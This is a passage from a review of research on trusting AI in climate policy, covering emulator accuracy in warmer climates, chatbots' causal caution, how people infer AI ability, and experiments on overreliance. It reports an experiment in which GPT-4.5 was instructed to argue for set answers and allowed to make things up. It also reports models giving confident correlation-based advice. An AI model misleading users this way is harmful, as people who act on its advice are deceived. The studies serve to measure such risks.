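| 2015–2023 | −2.9% | +2.3% | −3.6% | +1.9% | +4.8% | +5.2% |
| Deep cuts, to 2100 | −3.6% | +4.2% | −4.2% | +3.8% | +4.6% | +4.8% |
| Very high emissions, to 2100 | −3.9% | +7.2% | −4.6% | +6.7% | +8.2% | +8.4% |

With a second physical model, every change went in the same direction but was smaller.

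The two simpler networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM, predicted temperature better in the new climates than in the old one, probably because steady warming is easier to reproduce than the fluctuations of earlier decades. All three networks predicted rainfall less well in the new climates, and their performance fell further with higher emissions. Someone who checked only temperature would have concluded that U-Net and ConvLSTM could handle a hotter world, and might then have relied on their rainfall predictions to plan drains.

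ClimaX had the lowest error in every test, before and after the change of climate, although its rain error grew the most and ConvLSTM's grew the least. Under very high emissions, ClimaX's rain error rose from 0.793 to 0.860 on the study's scale, which was still lower than the other models' errors. A planner choosing among the three should still choose ClimaX, but should not expect it to perform as well as it did on the past climate.

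The 8% loss is weak evidence of how the best emulators would perform. The networks in this study had errors of 0.8 to 1.1 even on familiar data, while leading emulators achieve 0.2 to 0.3. A network that fits the past badly may have little accuracy left to lose. Navarro and colleagues attribute the larger errors partly to using standard training settings rather than tuning each network. The figures are also averages over 2015 to 2100, so they may hide larger errors near the end of the century, when the climate is furthest from the training data.

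### Winter and summer as a stand-in for warming

Some of that 8% may not come from the networks at all. If rain in a hotter world is more erratic, any model will predict it less well, including one trained on that world. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues criticise earlier tests for ignoring this, and they correct for it with a ratio:

relative error = (error of an emulator trained on other conditions) / (error of an emulator trained on the test conditions).

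Suppose an emulator trained on winter has an average error of 3 when tested on summer, and one trained on summer has an average error of 2. The ratio is 1.5. Because both are tested on summer, the 50% increase in error comes from the change of season rather than from how hard summers are to predict.

They used seasons because existing data already contain these real changes in conditions. To check that seasons are a fair substitute for warming, they trained up to 200 small network designs to predict monthly rainfall. Each design was trained on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, then trained again on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that performed better on the warmer season also performed better on the later years. The link was unreliable where warming had so far made little difference compared with the seasons.

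The main test covered seven designs of emulator for clouds and other small-scale processes, five of them top entries in a public competition. The researchers trained each design on one season in one region, then tested it on that region's other three seasons. Four seasons, four regions and three repeats gave 336 trained emulators and 1,008 tests. The relative error tended to grow as conditions moved further from the training data, in every region and for every design. Exceptions included cases where an emulator trained on another season did better than one trained on the test season.

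Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to work outside its training data. That goes further than their evidence. They tested only emulators for use inside a hybrid system, not those that simulate the whole atmosphere. They also trained each emulator on a single season, whereas one in real use would have data from the whole year, including hot summers. The simulation behind the data covered ten years of an unchanging climate, so the test involved new temperatures and humidities but not rising carbon dioxide. The test is good evidence that error grows with distance from the training data, but it does not show how large the error would be in a world three degrees warmer.

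### What helps an emulator transfer

Building physics into a model helps it work in conditions it wasn't trained on. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the sunlight and heat radiation that reach the ground, training each on June to August and testing it on all seasons. The most robust was a set of physical equations that has only 38 adjustable numbers and treats clear and cloudy skies separately, but it was also the least accurate on the season it was fitted to. The researchers then built a network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies, giving each part only the inputs relevant to it. This network held up better in new seasons than the other networks and was much more accurate than the equations in the training season. However, this approach requires someone to know in advance how to divide the problem.

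They also cite earlier studies in which other methods helped. One is to rewrite the inputs so that they change less as the climate warms. For example, warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, so the amount of vapour in a hotter world will exceed anything in the training data, but relative humidity will still mostly lie between 0 and 100%. In the wheat example, this makes a summer of 28°C resemble the summers on record. Another is to combine the predictions of several networks.

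These tests offer little support for training on several climate models. ClimaX had earlier been trained on a large collection of simulations, and its error still grew most, though all those simulations were of the past. Navarro and colleagues instead recommend training on several different emissions futures. They did not test this, but the reasoning is sound, because if an emulator has trained on simulations of very low and very high emissions, a path between them falls within the range of its training. Planners benefit from this overlap with the training data, even though it would spoil a researcher's test. They then depend on the physical simulations being accurate for those futures, as climate science already does.

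### Where emulators are useful

The main argument for emulators is their speed. Suppose a city wants to know about floods that occur on average once in 200 years. Five physical simulations of a thirty-year period contain 150 years of weather, so on average they include less than one such flood. A thousand emulator runs contain 30,000 years and about 150 such floods. But the five simulations provide little evidence of what these floods should look like, so the emulator's floods are hard to check.

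Schmidt and colleagues list rare extremes among the uses of emulators, along with adding local detail to coarse maps, correcting known biases and projecting the results of new emissions paths. They distinguish emulators that copy a physical simulation from those that go beyond it. Scientists can check a copy with the diagnostics they use for the original, but an emulator that adds something new is harder to check because its output has no exact counterpart in a physical simulation.

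One of their proposals is for scientists to use emulators to find where another physical simulation would reduce uncertainty most, run that simulation, and use its results to improve the emulator. This carries little risk even if the emulator is unreliable, because an error would waste some computing time rather than lead to a flood wall built to the wrong height.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that a useful emulator must suit a clearly defined scientific purpose, be trustworthy within that scope, and be easy for other researchers to adopt. Testing should follow from the purpose. An emulator for flood planning should reproduce extremes and the way wind and rain occur together, as well as averages. Another check is to calculate the damage from both the emulator's weather and the physical simulation's, and see whether the results agree. Schmidt and colleagues also describe the opposite of overtrust,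 in which climate scientists ignore emulators that could help them, partly because they prefer models whose faults they already know.

### When chatbots warn about causation

Policy advice is harder to test than an emulator because there is often no agreed answer to compare it with. Researchers can still check whether the advice has qualities that good advice should have, such as caution in making causal claims. A decision to act depends on what the action will change, and a correlation may not show that.

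*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four language models: OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. In each of six scenarios, companies had adopted AI and something had improved, but the evidence could not show that AI was the reason. In one, firms with AI agents held fewer meetings, but firms that already wanted fewer meetings may have been more likely to buy the agents. Each scenario had two prompts with the same data. One asked the model to examine causal relationships in the data academically, and the other asked for advice that managers could use. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of 480 answers.

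Another run of Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, meaning it named a specific problem, such as another factor that could explain the result. Okumura scored 50 of the answers himself without seeing the automatic scores, and agreed with 90% of them. He also repeated the requests for advice and replied to each answer with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

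| Model | Cautious when asked to examine the data | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The models could explain the problem but rarely raised it when asked for advice. Almost all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether the company should adopt AI. In that scenario, 34 of 40 answers were cautious, compared with 1 of 200 in the other five, where the user had more or less decided and wanted help with a proposal or an explanation. Okumura noticed this pattern afterwards, and only one scenario involved an undecided user, so the pattern still needs a proper test.

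The academic prompt and the follow-up both mentioned causal relationships, but the request for advice did not. The drop in the table may therefore reflect whether the user mentioned causation more than whether the user wanted advice. Either way, a ministry that tested one of these models on questions about causation would have seen near-perfect results, and its staff could still have received confident plans based on a correlation. The follow-up sentence works well, but only a user who has already spotted the problem would think to send it.

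The prompts were all in Japanese and about business, so the results may not apply to climate policy. The study did not test similar policy requests, such as a mayor asking a chatbot to present the case for a congestion charge because cities with one have cleaner air. It also does not cover the newer models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released since.

### Small remedies for large problems

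A 2025 study in *Environmental Research Letters*, led by Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia, analysed four chatbots' answers to questions about nine environmental issues. The answers consistently favoured incremental remedies over radical ones, according to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*. They emphasised the responsibility of governments, gave less attention to businesses, investors and social justice, and largely left out indigenous and local knowledge.

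According to TUN's *Study Uncovers Biases in AI Chatbots’ Environmental Discussions*, Van der Ven said the chatbots leaned heavily on past experience. If so, the fault would be similar to an emulator's, since old data would limit what the chatbots can produce. But the answers alone can't show why a chatbot gave them, and the companies' efforts to make chatbots uncontroversial could limit the answers in the same way.

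A preference for small steps is harder to call an error than a misplaced hurricane, because the choice between taxing fuel a little more and redesigning cities depends partly on values, and a cautious answer may be right. The study's criticism is stronger where there is evidence about whether a remedy works. Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* reports that Van der Ven was surprised by how often the chatbots recommended public awareness and education, which he says overwhelming evidence suggests do not work. If the user asked for the full range of options, leaving out radical ones is a fault whatever one's values, because a reader can't weigh a remedy that isn't listed.

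The chatbots included GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023. Updated versions in the study were as biased as older ones, but this is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026. Researchers could easily test those models with the same nine sets of questions.

In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven warns that the danger arises "if AI users treat this text uncritically". Neither his study nor Okumura's included users, so neither could show whether people do this. An official who asks a chatbot for ideas may already have reports with bolder ones, and a manager who receives an overconfident plan may know why the meetings stopped.

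## How people infer what an AI can do from what they have seen it do

Organisations use tools beyond their scope for reasons such as saving money, but individuals also do it because they judge a tool by what they have already seen it do. A planner who has watched a chatbot summarise a difficult report may expect it to estimate the effect of a fuel tax equally well. That would often be a fair guess about a colleague, since people who are good at one kind of analysis tend to be good at related kinds, but an AI may be good at one kind and poor at a related one.

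### Judging an AI like a student

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. In their model, people assume that a single underlying ability determines how well an AI does on every task in a field, and that tasks which are hard for humans are also hard for the AI. Designers of standardised tests use similar models to score students.

An invented example shows what such a model implies. A strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 90% and 20%. The strong student is three times as likely to solve a hard problem but only slightly more likely to solve an easy one, so solving a hard problem is much better evidence of ability. The weak student is five times as likely to fail an easy problem (10% against 2%) but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%), so failing an easy problem damages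 a student's reputation more.

This is sound reasoning about students. It goes wrong with an AI whose errors have little to do with how hard people find the task. Dreyfuss and Raux allow for people who project only in part:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (real difficulty for the AI).

Someone with λ = 1 projects completely, and someone with λ = 0 does not project at all.

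To test the model, the researchers collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how many adults got each one wrong. GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT in August 2023, solved 82% of them and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on the easy ones. The researchers then paid 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems. The average estimate was around 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. People therefore trusted ChatGPT too much on problems that looked easy and too little on those that looked hard.

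Participants could then revise an earlier estimate after seeing whether ChatGPT had solved a different problem. A success raised the estimate more if the problem was hard for humans, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy. The fitted results imply that a success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% fail. The difference between failures on easy and hard problems was smaller, at about 5 points.

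### Why the theory predicts all-or-nothing adoption

Suppose a firm has easy and hard problems, and can give each kind to people or to an AI. People solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of both. The firm should give the AI only the hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who projects completely can never settle on this policy. A manager has settled on a policy when it is the best choice given the manager's belief, and that belief best fits the policy's results.

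A common formula from test scoring can illustrate the proof:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

If people's ability is set to 0, their results imply a difficulty of −1.27 for the easy problems and 1.21 for the hard ones. A manager who tries the AI on the hard problems sees it solve 66%, which implies an ability of 1.87. An AI with that ability should solve 96% of the easy problems, so the manager gives it those too. The AI solves only 66% of them, but the manager still tries to explain both results with a single ability, and the best fit is about 0.90.

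| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| People's success rate | 78% | 23% |
| AI's real success rate | 66% | 66% |
| Manager's estimate for the AI, after trying it on hard problems | 96% | 66% |
| Manager's estimate for the AI, after trying it on both | 90% | 42% |

Both final estimates are higher than the human rates, so the manager keeps giving the AI every problem. A manager who starts with the easy problems makes the opposite mistake. The AI does worse than people on those, so the manager infers that it would solve only 14% of the hard problems and stops using it. The manager then sees no further results that could correct this belief.

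### Sixty rounds with "Morgan" or a black box

Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment with the same success rates. Participants saw 60 problems, half easy and half hard, each labeled as such. They gave each problem to a random person or to the AI, saw whether their pick solved it, and earned three cents for each success. At the end, they chose whether a person or the AI would handle ten more problems of each type.

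Fifty-nine participants used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. The other 58 used the same AI, but it was called "black box" and the instructions avoided comparing it to a person. The researchers expected the plainer presentation to reduce projection.

| Final choice | Human-like AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for all problems | 34% | 15% |
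| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

The black box also lowered people's initial expectations, which explains part of the difference, but an effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Even with Morgan, 55% of participants chose the split that, under the theory, someone who projects completely would never choose. Most people either projected only partly or learned from the sixty results. The 34% figure also doesn't show how common over-adoption is elsewhere, because the researchers picked success rates that would make it likely.

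An earlier run with 309 people gave a weaker result. The black box again reduced full adoption, but it did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so in the second run they described the two types as grade-school and high-school level. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. Participants' estimates of the AI's success rates are some evidence that presentation affects projection. At the end of the earlier run, people who rated Morgan 10 points higher on easy problems also rated it about 2.6 points higher on hard ones. With the black box, the two ratings were almost unrelated.

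Over-adoption did little harm in this experiment. On the 20 final problems, the best choice would produce an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for people alone. Using this AI for everything would therefore be better than not using it at all. Over-adoption would do much more harm with a tool that did well on one task and very badly on the other.

Commercial chatbots look more like Morgan than like the black box. According to *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), earlier research found that people expect human-like interfaces to be better at tasks suited to human intelligence, and that people tend to decide a language model either can or cannot do something, with nothing in between.

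### Too little trust in a parenting chatbot

Human projection can also put people off a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org that matches parents' questions to answers that staff have checked. Most of its answers are useful, but it sometimes gives a good answer to a question the parent didn't ask. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install the seat, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

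The researchers showed 905 people, nearly all parents or hoping to become parents, five real exchanges with a chatbot called Dewey. The first three answers were good and the last two were useless. Half of the participants saw mistakes a person might make, and the other half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated equally useless. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange mistakes. At the end, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes asked for a link to Dewey rather than to a set of articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen strange mistakes used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others. These were only about 6 and 15 people, so the evidence on actual use is weak.

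A new user knows little about how an AI works, and treating it like a person provides a starting guess, so Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational. Judging the AI separately on each kind of task would avoid the error but would take many more observations. How much projection misleads users depends on how closely the AI's difficulties match people's, which varies between models. GPT-4, which Dreyfuss and Raux tested on the same mathematics problems, solved nearly all the easy ones and only slightly fewer of the hard ones, so people who expected it to do well on both would have been roughly right.

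### Performance on the questions people choose

A standard test scores a model on a fixed set of questions. In practice, users decide which questions to give it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the two kinds of performance as

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)) and Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x)).

Here f is the model, x is a question, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In a standard test, p(x) is the proportion of test questions that are x. In use, h(x | f) is the proportion of questions people give the model that are x, which depends on what they believe it can do. Those beliefs come from the "human generalization function", the way people revise their expectations about one question after seeing the model's answer to another.

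When people infer what a model can do from what they have seen it do, a better model can perform worse in use. Suppose models A and B both answer every arithmetic question correctly. A can do nothing else, while B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic, and every answer they get from it is right. The same user concludes that B can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are equal numbers of each, a third of B's answers are wrong. B still gives twice as many right answers as A, so the user is worse off with B only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

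To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then change their estimate. When the researchers paired questions at random, participants usually kept their original estimate. The researchers then used an algorithm to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, so the full set of judgements overstates how often people generalise.

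When a model answers one question well, people expect it to do well on questions that seem related, such as chemistry and metabolism, but not on everything. The risk for a planner is therefore greatest with neighbouring tasks. A planner who sees a model explain the economics of fuel taxes well may trust it to estimate the effect of one. Models can fail even when two questions are very similar. Meta's Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions some football players held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

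The researchers trained a small language model to imitate participants' judgements, and used it to measure how well people would anticipate the successes and failures of eight models. Confidence in answers that turn out right raises the score, as does doubt about answers that turn out wrong. The threshold in the table is how sure a user must be before using one of the eight models. A 50% threshold suits a task in which a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and a 99% threshold suits one in which it does 99 times as much harm.

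| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when mistakes counted for little and worst when they counted very heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

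The evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests. At the 99% threshold, all eight models score within 0.013 of each other. The calculation also adjusts for how many questions each model gets wrong, so at that threshold the score mostly reflects how confident people would be in a model on the questions it gets wrong. By this measure, people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca roughly a 60% chance of being right on the questions each model got wrong. GPT-4's mistakes were about as hard to foresee as those of Alpaca, a much weaker model, but GPT-4 makes fewer of them, so a user could still be better off with it.

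Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In it, a worker with limited time chooses how many projects to take on and how much effort to put into each. A worker who overestimates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI then lowers total output. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always helps. The paper has no experiment, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

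### Carrying confidence to the next task

Newer experiments have tested parts of this account. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between the tasks. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than other participants' at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

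Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational person would judge an AI afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because an AI that is good at one task may well be better than average at another. Their second finding is more worrying for policy work. As results came in, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. Their first expectations therefore lasted longer than they should have, even with feedback after each attempt. A planner who asks about flooding in 2060 gets no feedback, so they will keep whatever confidence they bring from other tasks.

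The study that comes closest to replicating human projection mostly did not find it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded. If people judge an AI as they would a student, errors on simple diagrams should have lowered the bids more than errors on complex ones.

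People responded to mistakes, with the average bid falling from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors on simple diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more than errors on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the pattern of errors was easy to spot for both kinds of diagram, so participants could learn where the tool failed without relying on an analogy with people. If so, projection should matter most when a tool's failures follow no obvious pattern, or when users see too few failures to find the pattern.

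Nobody appears to have repeated the delegation experiment or the survey of 79 tasks with the models of late 2026. Newer models get far more right, which changes how far off people's judgments of them might be, and users have had three more years to learn how the models behave. The participants were mostly members of the public, recruited online for short tasks with clear right answers, and none of the tasks was a policy decision. Officials know their own field better, which may help them notice a bad answer, but they will rarely see sixty results before they have to choose.

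### Belief without a track record

People may also credit an AI with an ability they have never seen it use. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A holds one dollar. Box B holds three dollars if an AI predicted the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking only Box B.

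The four studies involved 1,305 people. In the first two, between 41% and 45% of participants who faced an AI predictor took only Box B. When a random device filled the box, 26% did so in the first study and 15% in the second. The AI therefore accounts for only some of these choices. Participants had no information about the AI's accuracy, and the experimenters used no real predictions. Exchanging messages with GPT-4.1 beforehand made no significant difference.

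Naito and Shirado suggest that these participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Someone who reasons this way and thinks the AI is right with probability *p* expects 3*p* dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) from both, so Box B alone looks better only if *p* is above two thirds. On average, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62%, and those who took one box did not rate it significantly higher than those who took both. Belief in the AI's accuracy therefore does not explain the choice by itself. Naito and Shirado think people also differ in how closely they tie their final decision to what they expect themselves to do.

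In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. In the last round, 31% still took only Box B and earned nothing, twice the rate with a random device in the second study. However, the AI was wrong only about people who took one box, so many of those who took both had seen it predict correctly.

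Predictions by human experts produce the effect too. In written scenarios about job interviews, phone coupons and freelance work, 37% of choices followed the one-box pattern when a human expert made the prediction, 27% when an AI did, and 11% when nobody did. The effect does not seem to come from ignorance of the technology, since people who knew more about AI were more likely to take only Box B.

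## How often people follow wrong AI advice

Overtrust in an AI causes harm only when someone acts on it. To measure how often people do, researchers run experiments in which they know the AI's advice is wrong and count how many participants follow it. The rates vary widely between experiments, partly because the error was much easier for participants to spot in some than in others.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

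*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

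In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so in the second experiment the researchers showed recorded wrong answers instead. The rates were then 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

In the other three experiments, half of the participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table gives the results of the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants. In that experiment, those playing for money saw a reminder of the stakes with every question. Wrong answers are whatever remains after the other two columns.

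| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Over the three experiments, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. They answered more questions with the AI, so it must have led them to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right. Yet they were more confident with the AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, their average was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. For participants with money at stake, the averages were 38 and 74.

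Financial incentives helped a little. People consulted the AI less often (for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3), gave more right answers and said "I don't know" more. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no significant weakening in any of the three experiments. Still, under the payment rule, the average participant in the table lost about 3 cents without the AI and 36 cents with it.

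Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants who had the AI and money at stake put their confidence at about 74%, so answering made sense by their own estimate, but only 17% of their answers in that experiment were correct. Their main mistake was therefore overestimating how reliable the answer was, which fits overtrust better than laziness. However, people consulted the AI less when money was involved, which suggests that convenience mattered too.

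In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. When nothing was at stake, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

These experiments measure the harm done by wrong advice, not the average effect of AI. The researchers chose the questions because the model failed on them, and the stronger models they tried often answered all but one of them correctly. With a tool that is usually right, fewer "I don't know" answers could be an improvement. It is untested whether people would give up those answers as readily with such a tool.

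### An adviser that is always wrong

Nobody told the film participants when the AI had misled them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people do find out. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up.

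The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth, the adviser argued against the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about.

Students ended up with the adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. They were so unsure of these answers that the researchers estimated they would switch by chance about 40% of the time. Students whose adviser had always been wrong had noticed the problem, rating its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the adviser that was always right.

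Jones and colleagues report that, without feedback, people did not learn to tell good advisers from bad. A consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. With feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. The 21% is well below the 61% in the first experiment, probably because two of the later experiments ended on a question that participants felt sure about, which made them harder to persuade.

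An AI adviser instructed to mislead people is a worst case. Ordinary decision-support software has no such instructions, but a chatbot's arguments for an accidental error can be just as fluent.

### Pathologists and intensive-care nurses

Professionals have more knowledge they can use to spot bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model whose estimates were very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

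In 38 (7%) of the 560 estimates made with the AI, people followed its advice from the right side of the line to the wrong side, and in 29 they followed it from the wrong side to the right. Yet the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

Both results can be true because the experts tended to settle about halfway between their own estimate and the AI's. Suppose the true figure is 22%, the expert's first estimate is 15% and the AI's is 37%. The halfway point, 26%, is closer to the truth than either estimate but on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Averaging two estimates often reduces the error, but it will still push some cases across a threshold.

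The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so the experts accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. However, no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may have occurred because people can judge the same image differently the second time, and some of the improvement may come from practice.

Wrong advice did more harm to nurses. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested an AI that warns intensive-care staff about patients who may soon need emergency attention. The researchers also describe the study in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses to review ten past cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants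 worked without AI, with the AI's prediction as a percentage, with its notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A loss of 100% on such a measure means participants were no more worried about the emergencies than about the other patients, and a larger loss means they were more worried about the other patients.

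Those figures describe the best and worst cases, so they do not show whether the tool helps or harms overall. They do show that the AI could override what participants knew, because without the AI, participants easily handled some of the cases it got wrong. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference.

### Checking companies' emissions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to climate policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the experiment in its discussion of automation bias. The 2,784 participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, supposedly from an AI, for a particular year and category of emissions, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models make.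 They scored participants' answers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the errors where the figure belonged to another year or category. They caught 31% of the errors where the figure was in the right place but broke a rule about which emissions count, although the rules were on the screen. Beck and colleagues warn that this kind of checking may favour companies that report their emissions unclearly.

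Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). The extra work made them more willing to accept any figure, right or wrong.

About half of the participants had answered questions on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Among them, sceptics caught more errors than those with favourable attitudes. They also rejected more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall, partly because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. With an AI that was right nine times in ten, rejecting correct figures would have lowered the sceptics' accuracy more.

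A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. This is consistent with the film experiments, where participants won or lost money on every answer, because a small prize that most people won't get is a weaker incentive. Incentives also don't help people who don't understand the rules.

The experiment had no group that read the tables without the AI's suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people missed because of the AI. Someone who doesn't know which emissions count would probably misread the table even without suggestions.

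### What makes people rely too much

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments from the past decade, with 19,774 participants in all. They identify trust in the AI and task difficulty as the main causes of overreliance, and find that several other conditions make it worse.

One factor is the effort it takes to check the advice. When Kupfer and others asked 93 people to choose job candidates with an AI dashboard, those who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better choices. People checked less when the dashboard summarized each candidate as a single score, although their decisions in that experiment were no worse.

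Time pressure also makes people rely more on the advice, at least on some tasks. Cao and others found that people relied more on the AI when they had less time for their final decision, but resisted its advice better on spatial puzzles, which they could reason through. The pathologists showed a similar effect. When they followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one, their average error was 28 percentage points with a ten-second countdown and 19 without it, although these switches happened 19 times in each condition.

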